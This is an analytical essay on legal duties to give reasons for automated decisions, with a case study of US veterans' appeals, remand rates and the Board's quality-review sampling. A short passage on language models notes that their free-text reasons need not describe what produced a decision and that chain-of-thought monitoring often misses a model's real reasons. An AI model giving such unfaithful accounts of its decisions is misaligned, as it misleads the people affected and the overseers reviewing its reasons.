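# Duties to give reasons for automated decisions made by the million

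## What a duty to give reasons is for, and what scale and automation change

A duty to give reasons is a legal requirement that a decision come with a statement of why the decision-maker reached it. The duty may apply to a benefits office that stops a payment, a bank that refuses a loan, a consulate that turns down a visa or a social network that takes down a post. Courts and legislatures designed it for officials and judges who considered cases one at a time. It now often applies to mass adjudication, in which an office decides so many individual cases that each gets little time. Software increasingly makes these decisions, writes the reasons for them, or does both. Whether the duty still achieves anything under these conditions depends on what the reasons are meant to do.

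Legal duties to give reasons vary by jurisdiction and by type of decision. In the United States, a court judges a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time; the agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one, as Brandes recounts in *Record Sufficiency* (2026). EU law requires the EU's own institutions to state reasons, and the Digital Services Act extends a similar duty to private platforms, which must send a statement of reasons to users whose content or accounts they restrict. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, though Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that it applies only where no other EU law already grants the right, as the Consumer Credit Directive does for credit scoring. The United States has no general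 right to an explanation, but its credit law requires specific reasons for a refusal. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that duty remained in force after the consumer finance regulator withdrew guidance in May 2025 that had barred lenders from using a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

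### Cause, justification and explanation

Under such a duty, a reason is a consideration the decision-maker offers in support of the decision. People also use the word for three other things, and arguments about automated decisions often go wrong by confusing these meanings. The *cause* is whatever produced the decision. The *justification* is what makes the decision right under the rules that govern it. The *explanation* is what the decision-maker tells the person affected.

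The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but the government acts partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. If those members then present the tax as a health measure, they give its justification but leave out the financial interest that helped cause it.

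The cause, justification and explanation of an automated decision can also differ. Suppose a platform's image classifier removes a photograph of a surgical scar. The cause is a nudity score above the platform's threshold, due mostly to the amount of bare skin in the picture. If the platform's rules exempt medical images, the removal has no justification. The explanation is a notice that names the adult-content policy, and the user can't learn from it what caused the removal or that it was unjustified. A *faithful explanation* would name the factors that produced the decision. An *after-the-fact explanation* is one written after the decision is settled, and it may or may not be faithful.

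Górski thinks the law should require justification. On this view, the tables of weights that technical explanation tools produce are much like a record of the neurons that fired in a judge's brain during a hearing, which nobody asks for. An applicant needs the facts of the case, the provisions that apply and an argument that connects them. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, gives this view some support from how human judges decide. The legal realists, a school of American legal thought, held that judges tend to sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards, and Schauer accepts that many judicial opinions, maybe most, are not fully candid about how the judge reached the decision.

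Two arguments support holding a credit model to a stricter standard than a judge. The first is that people sometimes object to the actual cause of a decision. An applicant whom a lender turns down because of her age has a grievance even if the lender could have found a respectable ground for refusing her, and she will never learn that her age was the cause if the lender cites only that ground. The second is that a judge's opinion is useful even when it is a poor record of the judge's thinking, but this usefulness depends on conditions that automated decisions may not meet.

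### What a reason commits the giver to

Schauer's article "Giving Reasons" (1995) explains how this works, and the later book restates the explanation. A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol has given a reason to prescribe statins to other patients with high cholesterol, though something else about a particular patient may outweigh it. Similarly, someone who refuses one case because it has a certain feature accepts that feature as a ground for refusing every other case that has it, unless something else about that case outweighs it.

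That generality creates a commitment. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it helps feed starving children in Africa. The friend then asks him to donate to another charity that does the same. If he refuses, he has to explain why, perhaps by finding a difference between the charities or saying he can't afford it. Schauer compares this to promising, because other people rely on the reason and whoever gives it owes them consistency, or at least an account of the difference. Giving a reason also constrains decisions in future cases whose facts nobody has seen yet. A court that gives a narrow reason, or none, may be protecting its freedom to decide those cases later.

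To enforce the commitment, someone has to compare two cases and notice that the reason given in one would have changed the other. *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) is Schauer's example of a commitment that failed. The US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce racially restrictive covenants in property deeds because private discrimination becomes the state's own action once a court enforces it. That reason would also cover racist conditions in wills and landowners who use trespass law to exclude people by race, but the Court did not follow it there. Lawyers and scholars could catch the mismatch because the Court publishes its opinions and later litigants stood to gain by citing *Shelley*.

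Little of that machinery exists in mass adjudication. A person who is refused sees only her own letter. She usually cannot see the file of a similar applicant who was approved the day before, and she often has no lawyer who would know to look for it. Rising caseloads led courts themselves to loosen the link between giving a reason and being committed to it. From 1986 to 2008, appeals filed in the US federal courts of appeals rose by 110 percent, while the number of judges rose by 15 percent. Schauer describes how those courts dispose of easy cases by ruling from the bench, issuing orders without opinions, or writing short opinions for the parties alone and denying them any force as precedent. He finds little fault with this as long as judges do not use it to excuse laziness. Still, a reason without force as precedent explains a decision but commits the decision-maker to little in later cases,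 and the ordinary refusal letter gives that kind of reason.

### Constraint, disclosure and recourse

Writers list different purposes for reason-giving. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, says that reasons let individuals challenge decisions and let courts review them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, stress legitimacy and treat reasons as a kind of substitute for supervision, since the public cannot watch its officials decide in real time. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, list four purposes: better decisions, due process, respect for the human agency of both parties, and the authority of the decision-maker. Most of these purposes depend on three questions that evidence can help answer: whether the duty changes decisions, whether the stated reason shows what drove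 the decision, and whether the person affected can do anything with it.

*Constraint* is the effect of the duty on the decisions themselves. Having to write down a reason slows a human decision-maker and pushes her towards outcomes she can defend. When judges cannot compose an acceptable opinion for an outcome, they say it "will not write". Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that no such pressure acts on a prediction model, so the duty largely fails to improve its decisions. That seems right about a trained model when it scores a case, but less convincing about the people who choose the model. A lender that must give specific reasons has a motive to use a model that can supply them, and Górski reports that banks do tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, though mainly for the benefit of their own developers. The argument also fits poorly with a language model that writes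 out its working, or chain of thought, before its answer, because the writing can change the answer.

*Disclosure* is how far a stated reason shows what drove the decision, and nobody can judge it from the statement alone. Brandes wrote three synthetic decision records, made 164 variants with one defect each, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record whose rule, scope and route of challenge were all blank. Brandes separates four properties of a record: whether it has the right form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was correct. General-purpose software can check only the first. A reader has to judge whether the answers are specific enough to use, and checking whether the record is true requires outside evidence, such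 as logs or a rerun of the system with one fact changed.

*Recourse* is the ability of the person affected to contest the decision or change its outcome by acting on the reason. In one of Górski's examples, a 55-year-old loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved her at 50. The statement may be faithful, but she cannot change her age. If she learns instead that cancelling some credit cards would change the decision, she can act on that. The reason about age could still be the basis of a discrimination claim. Changing the outcome and contesting the decision require different information, and a single sentence in a letter may help with only one of them.

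People's acceptance of a decision is a poor measure of whether the reasons given for it served any of these purposes. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues find that explanations from software support the decision-maker's authority very well. They consider this a danger because a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a decision even when the explanation is false. Respect for the person also matters, but a reason that is false or that she can't use shows her little respect.

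### Where the reason comes from

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. If a program refuses a housing allowance because the applicant's income is above the limit, the reason is the rule it applied and the fact that triggered that rule. Software can compute this reason from the decision correctly every time. Schauer's commitment holds automatically, since the program applies the same limit to everyone. But the reason does not justify the limit or show that the programmers translated the law correctly.

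A scoring model adds up many weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. In a simple model, software can calculate how much each input lowered the total relative to some reference applicant, and report the biggest items as *reason codes*, short standard reasons such as "length of credit history". The reason is still calculated from the decision itself, but it now depends on the choice of reference applicant. For a large neural network, the lender typically needs a separate program to produce explanations. One common choice, LIME, builds a simpler model that approximates the complicated one, sometimes badly, and explains the simpler model. A reason code also commits the lender less firmly. It is one consideration among several, and another applicant with an equally short history may get the loan because her income makes up for it, so the refused applicant could not hold the lender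 to the reason code as a rule.

Other systems, common in content moderation, are classifiers that sort an item into one of several fixed categories, such as "hate speech" or "scam", each with its own standard wording. Software can look up that wording with no extra work. But the category does little more than restate the decision. It leaves out what in the post led the classifier to choose it, and someone would have to write that part separately. When nobody does, the user gets *boilerplate*, standard wording reused across cases with little or nothing specific to the case.

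Automated decisions can also involve language models and agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps and call on other programs. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites several proposals to use such models as legal decision assistants and even as decision-makers. Here the model composes the reason as free text, rather than deriving it from the decision by calculation. The text can be specific and refer to the documents in the file, but nothing in the way a model generates it guarantees that it describes what produced the decision, whether a person, a score or the model itself decided. Kolt and colleagues judge that current methods, including monitoring chains of thought, often fail to capture the reasons for a model's outputs, and there is now considerable experimental evidence on this point.

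A language model's fluency probably also removes a check on bad decisions. A judge may find that they can't write a convincing justification for a bad outcome, but a language model can write a passable one for either outcome in a great many cases. And since it writes each paragraph afresh, the reason it gives in one case doesn't constrain the next unless somebody builds in a comparison. Offices can combine all of these systems. A benefits agency might run fixed rules first, send doubtful claims to a scoring model and have a language model draft the letter. Neighbouring sentences in that letter would then deserve quite different amounts of trust.

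### Who reads the reasons

The work of writing reasons used to limit how often decision-makers gave them. Schauer observes that trials would come to a standstill if trial judges had to explain every ruling on an objection or a motion. In its 2006 term, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions. Software removes almost all the work of writing reasons, but people still take as long to read them.

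Eight social media platforms filed roughly 3.4 million statements of reasons a day in the second half of 2025, according to the count in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). Spending two minutes on each would take about 113,000 hours a day, which is the work of some 14,000 people reading for eight hours without a break, seven days a week. Two minutes is enough to read a short notice and think about it briefly, but not to find out how the platform treated similar posts.

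Even 14,000 readers, each getting about 240 statements a day, would not restore the comparison that Schauer's argument needs. Suppose a platform deletes one post and only demotes a near-identical one on the same day. If a supervisor assigns the statements at random, the chance that the same reader gets both is about 1 in 14,000. If the platform instead leaves the second post alone, it issues no statement about that post, so none of the readers will see it.

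Software could do the sorting by grouping similar posts and flagging the ones with different outcomes, but it would need the posts as well as the statements, and only the platform has both. The public statements contain only metadata, and Trujillo and colleagues note that nobody can use it to trace a particular post or user.

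## Veterans' appeals in the United States: decisions sent back for better reasons

Veterans' benefits in the United States are an unusual case of mass adjudication because a court closely reviews the reasons given. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides around 100,000 appeals a year and must explain every decision in writing. A veteran who loses can go to a court that has judged for more than three decades whether the Board's explanations are good enough. Because people make these decisions, rather than software, the record shows the effects of a strictly enforced duty to give reasons separately from those of automation.

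### From the regional office to the court

A claim starts at a regional office of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Staff there decide whether the veteran's condition stems from military service and, if so, rate how disabling it is as a percentage, which determines the monthly payment. According to Liermann (2023), of the charity Disabled American Veterans, a veteran who disagrees can ask a more senior official to review the same evidence, file a supplemental claim with new evidence, or appeal to the Board. The Board is part of the department and makes its final decision. The veteran then has 120 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that Congress created in 1988. The court takes no new evidence. It can affirm, modify or reverse the Board's decision, or remand it, which means sending it back for the Board to decide again.

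*Chavez v. McDonough* (Bryson, 2024) recounts how Benito Chavez, who served with the Army in Vietnam, went through all of these stages. Chavez claimed for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2005, and VA rated him 100 percent disabled. Two years later he asked VA to make the rating permanent. A new medical examiner found that his symptoms would probably last but would not completely prevent him from working, and in February 2008 the regional office cut his rating to 50 percent. It raised the rating to 70 percent when he objected, and the Board upheld that figure. The Board explained fairly specifically that therapy had helped and that Chavez had begun to experience emotions, confide in his wife and take an interest in things he enjoyed. But some of the treatment records it discussed dated from after the cut.

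### Why the court sends cases back

By statute, each Board decision must state its findings and conclusions on every material issue of fact and law, and the "reasons or bases" for them. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, found that phrase nowhere else in the United States Code and no sign that its drafters had anything specific in mind. In *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990), the court interpreted it to mean that the Board must identify the findings its decision depends on and explain which evidence it found persuasive or unpersuasive. Some later rulings hold that the Board can't simply list the evidence and must address issues that the file raises even if the veteran did not. Others hold that it needn't discuss every favourable document or imagine every possible argument. Ridgway and Ames think a judge could use these precedents to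 justify any outcome in any case.

When the court finds the reasons inadequate, it usually sends the case back, because US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court case behind that rule, a court can't uphold the decision on better grounds of its own, because that would mean making a choice Congress left to the agency.

Suppose the Board refuses a claim because it finds that the veteran never handled a certain chemical, but it explains that finding badly. The file also contains good evidence that his illness began in childhood. The court may suspect that the refusal was right, but it can't uphold the refusal on that ground because the Board never relied on the childhood evidence. It can't award the benefit either, since a poor explanation doesn't prove that the veteran qualifies. The court therefore sends the case back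 to the Board.

In Chavez's case, the veterans court could not tell from the Board's explanation whether he had materially improved, under the ordinary conditions of life and work, by the time VA cut his rating. It told the Board to explain this properly. Chavez appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, arguing that the veterans court had to restore his 100 percent rating instead. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in April 2024. Bryson held that the veterans court may remand whenever it can't evaluate a decision on the record before it. Sixteen years after VA cut the rating, the Board still had to say whether the cut was justified, and it could reach the same result with a better explanation.

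The Board's reasons were at least specific enough to expose a possible mistake that a vaguer decision might have hidden. Because the Board discussed the later treatment records, Chavez could object that they had no bearing on his condition in February 2008.

### How many decisions go back

Over three fiscal years, the court remanded, in whole or in part, about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed, according to Curda (2023) in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Inadequate explanation accounted for about three quarters of the reasons for remand that Board staff recorded. In fiscal year 2022, the court decided 8,164 appeals and affirmed the Board outright in only 411 (5 percent), by Liermann's count from the court's annual report. Hennings (2026), a former Board judge whose law firm now represents veterans,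 still relies on GAO's figure in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* and considers the remand rate materially unchanged for nearly two decades.

The 80 percent figure covers only the decisions that veterans appeal. These are 8 or 9 percent of all Board decisions, according to the Board's 2024 annual report, which Hennings cites. Appealed decisions are not a random sample, because nobody appeals a full award and lawyers look for cases with a flaw they can argue. Together, the two rates mean that the court sends back some part of roughly seven in every hundred Board decisions. They provide little evidence of how well the other 93 are explained, though the Board's own reviewers, who count only errors beyond debate, find no error in more than 90 percent of the drafts they sample.

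Most remands also result from settlements. Before a judge looks at an appeal, lawyers for the veteran and for VA usually meet in a mediation conference. If they agree that the Board erred, they file a joint motion and the court's clerk sends the case back. Kenneth Arnold, then the Board's vice chairman, testified at a November 2023 hearing that 78 percent of appeals go back without any judge of the court seeing them (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024).

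Arnold added that judges who do rule on the merits affirm the Board about 500 times a year and reverse it only one or two dozen times. That comparison leaves out the remands that judges order themselves. In fiscal year 2016, according to Ridgway and Ames, the court's eight active judges affirmed the Board on 856 issues, reversed it on 19 and remanded 1,138. One judge affirmed 52 percent of issues and another less than 20 percent, which suggests that the judges disagree about what an adequate explanation is.

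### What happens after a remand

Ridgway and Ames argue that most remands for better reasons are wasted effort. Their main evidence is Ridgway's study of every appeal the court remanded between 1 January and 3 March 2011. These appeals contained 225 issues, since a veteran may claim for several conditions at once. When the issues returned, the Board granted 15 percent of them at least in part, denied 9 percent, and sent the remaining 76 percent to the regional offices for more evidence. The Board generally has to do this when it learns of treatment records that nobody has obtained.

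For each issue the veteran eventually won, the study recorded whether the winning evidence was already in the file when the Board first ruled against the veteran. If it was, the remand plausibly corrected a mistake; otherwise, the remand mainly gave the veteran time to build a stronger case.

| Basis of the grant | Granted as soon as the issue returned to the Board | Granted after at least one further remand | All grants |
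|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence already in the file | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| New evidence | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 57 | 92 |

Ridgway and Ames focus on the 32 issues that veterans won on the old evidence, 14 percent of the 225. They apply that rate to the 1,138 issues that judges remanded in fiscal year 2016, which gives about 162 corrected errors. With the 19 outright reversals, the total is 181, or 6.5 percent of all the issues before those judges.

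The same table shows that veterans eventually won 92 of the 225 issues, or 41 percent. Better explanations from the Board can't account for most of these wins. Many veterans first find a lawyer when they go to court, and a remand for better reasons lets that lawyer add medical opinions and records, so in practice it is often a second hearing with legal help.

The 14 percent success rate is not as clearly low as Ridgway and Ames suggest. The Board had already refused these claims on the same evidence, and it granted only 12 to 15 percent of all issues in those years, so 14 percent at the second attempt is not trivial. But they concede that many of the 32 may have been close calls that the Board resolved the other way when it looked again. Measuring how much the court's criticism contributed would have required a comparison group of refusals that the Board reconsidered without it. The sample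 is also small, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and it covers all the court's remands, not only those about explanations.

A similar dispute came up at the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing. Representative Scott Franklin told Arnold that something changes after 69 percent of remands. Arnold replied that this analysis counted changes up to three years later, when the case was entirely different. Both could be right, since Franklin was counting veterans' eventual outcomes and Arnold was asking whether the Board's original decision had been wrong.

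### Whether the court should decide the facts itself

Ridgway and Ames want the court to stop asking for better explanations and decide whether the Board got the facts right. They think the court has misread *Chenery*, which protects an agency's power to make policy. An agency makes policy when it limits how much of a pollutant factories may emit, but whether a particular factory exceeded the limit is a question of fact. Courts have always been able to overturn an agency's clear factual mistakes, and most veterans' cases depend on similar questions of fact, such as what happened to one person in service.

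Under their proposal, the court would consider all the relevant evidence, including evidence the Board never mentioned, and decide whether the Board's finding was clearly wrong. If so, it would award the benefit; if not, it would affirm. The court could also rule on a theory the Board had overlooked when the evidence pointed strongly one way. It would still remand if the Board's explanation was too cursory to show a good-faith effort. In their example, the Board refuses a widow's claim because her husband was never exposed to radiation, although the file contains substantial medical evidence that his cancer first appeared during his service. The court could award the benefit if that evidence were overwhelming. The example is based on *Byron v. Shinseki* (2012), in which the Federal Circuit required a remand. The Federal Circuit would have to overrule that decision to allow the award.

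But clear error is hard to show. The court reversed the Board on fewer than 1 percent of issues in 2016. It would reverse more often if it could no longer remand so freely, but many of the veterans whose cases now go back would lose, including some who were right. If a number of the 32 successful issues were close calls, the original refusals in those cases weren't clearly wrong, and the court would have affirmed them.

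Ridgway and Ames partly answer this. Under a law that took effect in 2019, a veteran who loses in court can file again with new evidence without losing years of back payments, so remands are less necessary for keeping the file open. Refiling doesn't help a veteran whose evidence was good enough the first time and who has nothing new to add.

Liermann defends close review on the ground that the law requires the Board to consider every theory under which a veteran might qualify, and that doing so can in many cases lead to an award, though he doesn't say how many. Curda reports that court officials told GAO that when VA's lawyers agree to a remand, they generally acknowledge a legal or factual error or a need for more information. This is weaker evidence of bad decisions than it sounds, because these agreements often involve "a lot of horse trading", as Mary Ann Flynn, who heads those lawyers,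 told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs. Veterans' lawyers also collect $45 to $50 million a year in fee awards, almost all of it in remanded cases, according to Arnold. He described a veteran who already had the maximum rating and whose lawyers still won two remands for further explanation, neither of which changed anything.

Accountability is a better defence of *Chenery* than the number of awards it produces. The rule ensures that the officials accountable for a decision adopt the grounds for it, and it stops the agency's lawyers from inventing those grounds later, an argument that Ridgway and Ames quote from the legal scholar Kevin Stack. A less drastic reform would keep the rule but shorten the delay. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a proposal for the court to keep a case while the Board deals with an issue it missed.

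### Longer reasons and the same share of awards

The strongest case for strict review would be that it improves decisions for the great majority of veterans, who never go to court. The Board knows that any refusal may come before a judge, so it might learn to decide more carefully. It did start writing much longer and more complex decisions because they now had to survive judicial review, according to its annual reports from the early 1990s, which Ridgway and Ames quote.

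Ridgway and Ames found no matching change in how often claimants won. The Board granted between 12 and 15 percent of issues every year from fiscal year 2005 to 2016, excluding rulings that only reopened an old claim. Between 2009 and 2016, the share of issues it refused fell from 45 to 24 percent, while the share it remanded to the regional offices rose from 37 to 54 percent. Nearly 80 percent of those remanded issues later came back to the Board. The average appeal took 462 days in fiscal year 1991 and 1,698 days in 2016, not counting time spent on remand.

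They blame the court for most of this delay, and the timing supports them. The Board remanded between 13 and 21 percent of appeals a year in the decade before judicial review, and half of them in fiscal year 1992. But the court enforces more than the duty to give reasons. One of their clearest examples is a 2016 ruling that required extra medical tests, which have nothing to do with how well the Board explains its decisions. After that ruling, the remand rate in certain muscle and joint claims rose from 54 to 62 percent in a single month. These figures therefore don't show how much of the delay is due to the duty to give reasons.

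A flat award rate is also a crude measure of quality, because the Board could grant 13 percent of issues every year and still get better at choosing which ones to grant. Ridgway and Ames's data make it unlikely that the court's scrutiny led to many more awards, but they can't rule out that the Board's choices improved.

There are good reasons to doubt it, though. In fiscal year 2016, nearly half of the recorded reasons for remand were that the Board had discussed a point but not thoroughly enough. A Board judge can respond to that criticism by writing a longer explanation, or by sending the case away for more evidence, without reconsidering the outcome. Judges on the court disagree about how much explanation is enough, and they issue fewer than 2 percent of their decisions as precedents, so the Board gets little guidance it can apply to later cases. The Board also hasn't made much use of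 the guidance it does get. According to Curda, Board officials told GAO that they had not analysed the underlying causes of the court's remands. A bill introduced in December 2025, *H.R. 6698* (2025), would require the Board to report each year on what contributes to remands and delay.

So the duty constrains what the Board writes much more visibly than what it decides. It also makes other veterans wait longer. Cases that the court sent back made up almost 14 percent of the Board's workload in fiscal year 2022, and because the Board must expedite them, they go ahead of ordinary appeals that no judge has yet considered.

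## Random quality review of veterans' decisions, and the arithmetic of sampling

The court reads only the decisions that veterans appeal, and only after the Board has issued them. An agency can also do its own *quality review*, which means checking a sample of decisions to measure or correct errors. The Board set up a quality review programme in 1998 to check drafts before it issued them. Because the Board chose the drafts at random, researchers could later test whether the review made any difference.

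### Reviewed and unreviewed decisions

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The Board had a team of full-time staff attorneys review a random 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions the court sent back. Ho and colleagues found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court sent them back. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the programme failed by the Board's own standards.

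Because the Board selected drafts at random, comparing later remands can show the effect of the review. A random draw gives the reviewed and unreviewed groups the same mix of judges, illnesses and difficult files, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. With tens of thousands of reviewed drafts, those differences are small, so any sizeable gap in later remands would have to come from the review. If the Board had picked the drafts that looked weakest, the court might have sent back more of the reviewed decisions than of the others, even if the reviewers had improved every one. If judges had volunteered their drafts, the more careful judges might have volunteered more, and a useless review would have looked effective.

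The result applies to the programme as a whole, though, and reviewers passed most drafts without writing a memorandum. Suppose they flag 6 in 100 drafts, and the court would otherwise send back about 7 in 100 decisions, flagged or not. Correcting every flagged draft perfectly would then lower the court's rate only from 7 percent to about 6.6 percent. With 30,000 reviewed drafts, chance can move a rate of 7 percent by about 0.3 points either way, so an improvement that small would be hard to detect. The experiment therefore shows that a programme which writes so few memoranda makes little difference in court, but it doesn't show that a good memorandum is useless.

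The comparison also can't detect an effect on the whole Board. If the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally. The court's figures show little sign of such an improvement. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports that the court reversed or remanded, at least in part, about 67 percent of decisions in fiscal years 1999 and 2000. Two decades later the court was remanding about 80 percent, though the two counts are not strictly comparable.

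### How the Board reported 94 percent accuracy

In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62 percent more than the year before, and reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate. Ho and Marcus dispute that figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The accuracy rate is the share of sampled drafts in which reviewers record no error, so it depends heavily on what the Board counts as an error.

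In the programme's early years, the reported accuracy rate depended heavily on what counted as an error. Reviewers checked each draft decision in six areas, including its explanation, format and spelling, and failed it for a single fault in any of them. The Board reported 87 percent accuracy for fiscal year 2001. When it recalculated the figure without format errors, at GAO's request, accuracy rose to 92 percent, although the decisions were the same. GAO sensibly recommended that the Board count only errors that would lead the court to reverse or remand, and VA agreed.

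According to the SIEPR article, the reviewers found defective explanations at one sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions, although a programme that followed that advice should find them about as often as the court does. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back about three quarters of them.

Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, defended the programme before the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs by pointing out that its random sample includes awards as well as the kind of refusals that reach the court. This is a fair objection to comparing the Board's 94 percent with the court's remand rate, but it doesn't explain the one-sixth figure, because in that case the reviewers and the court judged the same decisions.

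A better defence is that the reviewers and the court were applying different standards. According to Curda, Board officials told GAO that reviewers must respect a judge's discretion and look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable". GAO's 2002 report describes a veteran who says in one statement that he hurt his back in 1951 and in another that it was 1953. A judge may disbelieve him because of the discrepancy, and a reviewer who considers it trivial still records no error, since competent people could disagree. Whether an explanation is thorough enough is nearly always debatable too, so this standard probably excludes much of what the court objects to.

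The Board's records fit that reading. From fiscal year 2020 to 2022, the most common error that reviewers found in cases under the newer appeals system was an unnecessary remand to a regional office (31 percent of errors), followed by failure to address an issue (14 percent) and failure to address a theory or argument (12 percent). The court, by contrast, remands most often for inadequate explanation, which accounts for most of its remands.

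Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design". Each error a reviewer recorded might help one veteran, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that such performance measures affect an agency's funding. A forgiving definition of error kept the reported rate between 91 and 95 percent for more than a decade and left few drafts to correct. VA's general counsel questioned the rate in 2010 because the court was sending so many decisions back.

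Ames, one of the researchers, used to run the Board's review office and says he came to suspect that its work "was not benefiting veterans". He knows the programme first-hand, but he is also a critic of it and has since joined a law firm. The comparison of reviewed and unreviewed cases doesn't depend on his account. The claim about the Board's motives depends partly on how insiders interpret its records, and a sincere concern for judges' independence could have led to the same lenient standard.

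### What GAO found and how the Board responded

GAO examined the programme again in 2023. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers had read 1,779 draft decisions under the newer appeals system and found errors in 144, or 8.1 percent. Curda applied that rate to all 23,529 decisions of that type and estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 contained at least one error by the Board's own definition. Judges may have corrected some of the 144 before the decisions went out, but the Board didn't know because it didn't track what judges did with the reviewers' memoranda. Reviewers could send a memorandum only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed that there was an error, and the judge could then ignore it.

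One Board official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for fiscal years 2019 and 2020, so GAO could not verify the rates for those years. The Board also gave GAO two versions of a list of individual errors, one with 208 errors for 2020 and the other with 199, and could not explain the difference.

The Board has since made some changes, according to GAO's updates on Curda's four recommendations. From January 2024, more than one official took part in calculating the rate, and the Board's budget office reviewed the calculation. By June 2024, judges had to say in writing whether they agreed with a reviewer's criticism and whether they were fixing the error. GAO's updates, the latest from October 2024, still list all four as open. The Board rejected outright the recommendation to study how consistently its judges decide, because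 it thought pressure towards consistency would interfere with their independence.

The *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Board, "to the maximum extent practicable", to correct any error its reviewers find before it issues the decision. That would help veterans whose draft decisions are sampled, but it would not make reviewers find more errors, and it could give the Board another reason to keep its definition of error narrow.

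### How many cases reviewers have to read

Suppose an office wants to estimate its error rate from a random sample. Let *p* be the true rate and *n* the number of cases in the sample. Samples of that size give slightly different answers, and the typical distance between the answer and the truth is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In about 95 percent of samples the answer falls within 1.96 times that distance. To get within a margin *E*, the office therefore needs

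*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

To set its monthly sample size, the Board assumes an error rate of 10 percent and accepts a margin of error of five percentage points, which gives 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05², or about 138 cases. It actually samples about 137 a month under the older appeals system.

| Aim | Cases to read |
|---|---|
| Estimate an error rate of 10 percent to within 5 points | 138 |
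| Estimate an error rate of 6 percent to within 1 point | 2,170 |
| Estimate an error rate of 6 percent to within half a point | 8,670 |
| Estimate an error rate of 6 percent to within 1 point in each of 24 languages | 52,000 |
| Show that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000, if every case is clean | 30,000 |

The total number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula. A randomly chosen case provides almost the same information about the error rate whether it comes from a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. The total matters only when the sample is a sizeable part of it. For example, an office with 10,000 decisions a year would need about 1,780 cases instead of 2,170. This makes sampling attractive for mass adjudication, because the work of measuring the overall error rate hardly grows with the caseload.

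The work does grow with the number of separate questions. A platform that moderates posts in the EU's 24 official languages may want to know whether it makes more mistakes in Maltese than in German. Each language then needs its own sample of about 2,170 posts, or about 52,000 altogether. If the platform spread a single sample of 2,170 across all the languages, it would have about 90 posts per language and a margin of roughly five points either way, nearly as large as the error rate. Even with 52,000 posts, the margin on the difference between two languages is about 1.4 points, so the platform couldn't reliably distinguish an error rate of 6 percent from one of 7.

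Rare errors need a different calculation. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that errors occur in fewer than 1 case in 10,000, reviewers must read about 30,000 cases and find no errors. If they find one, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the eight platforms that file 3.4 million statements of reasons a day would make 340 mistakes a day.

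Reading 2,170 cases at two hours each would occupy two or three people for a year, and reading 30,000 would occupy more than thirty. Two hours is optimistic for a veteran's appeal, which typically involves thousands of pages of exhibits.

### When reviewers miss errors

All of these figures depend on reviewers recognising the errors they see. If reviewers miss some errors but never flag a sound decision, the rate they report is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. For example, if 40 percent of an office's decisions contain an error and reviewers catch 15 percent of those, the office reports an error rate of 6 percent, or 94 percent accuracy. These numbers are hypothetical and are not an estimate for the Board. Multiplying 6 percent by six would not give a valid estimate of the Board's true rate either, because the comparison with the court covers only decisions that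 veterans appealed.

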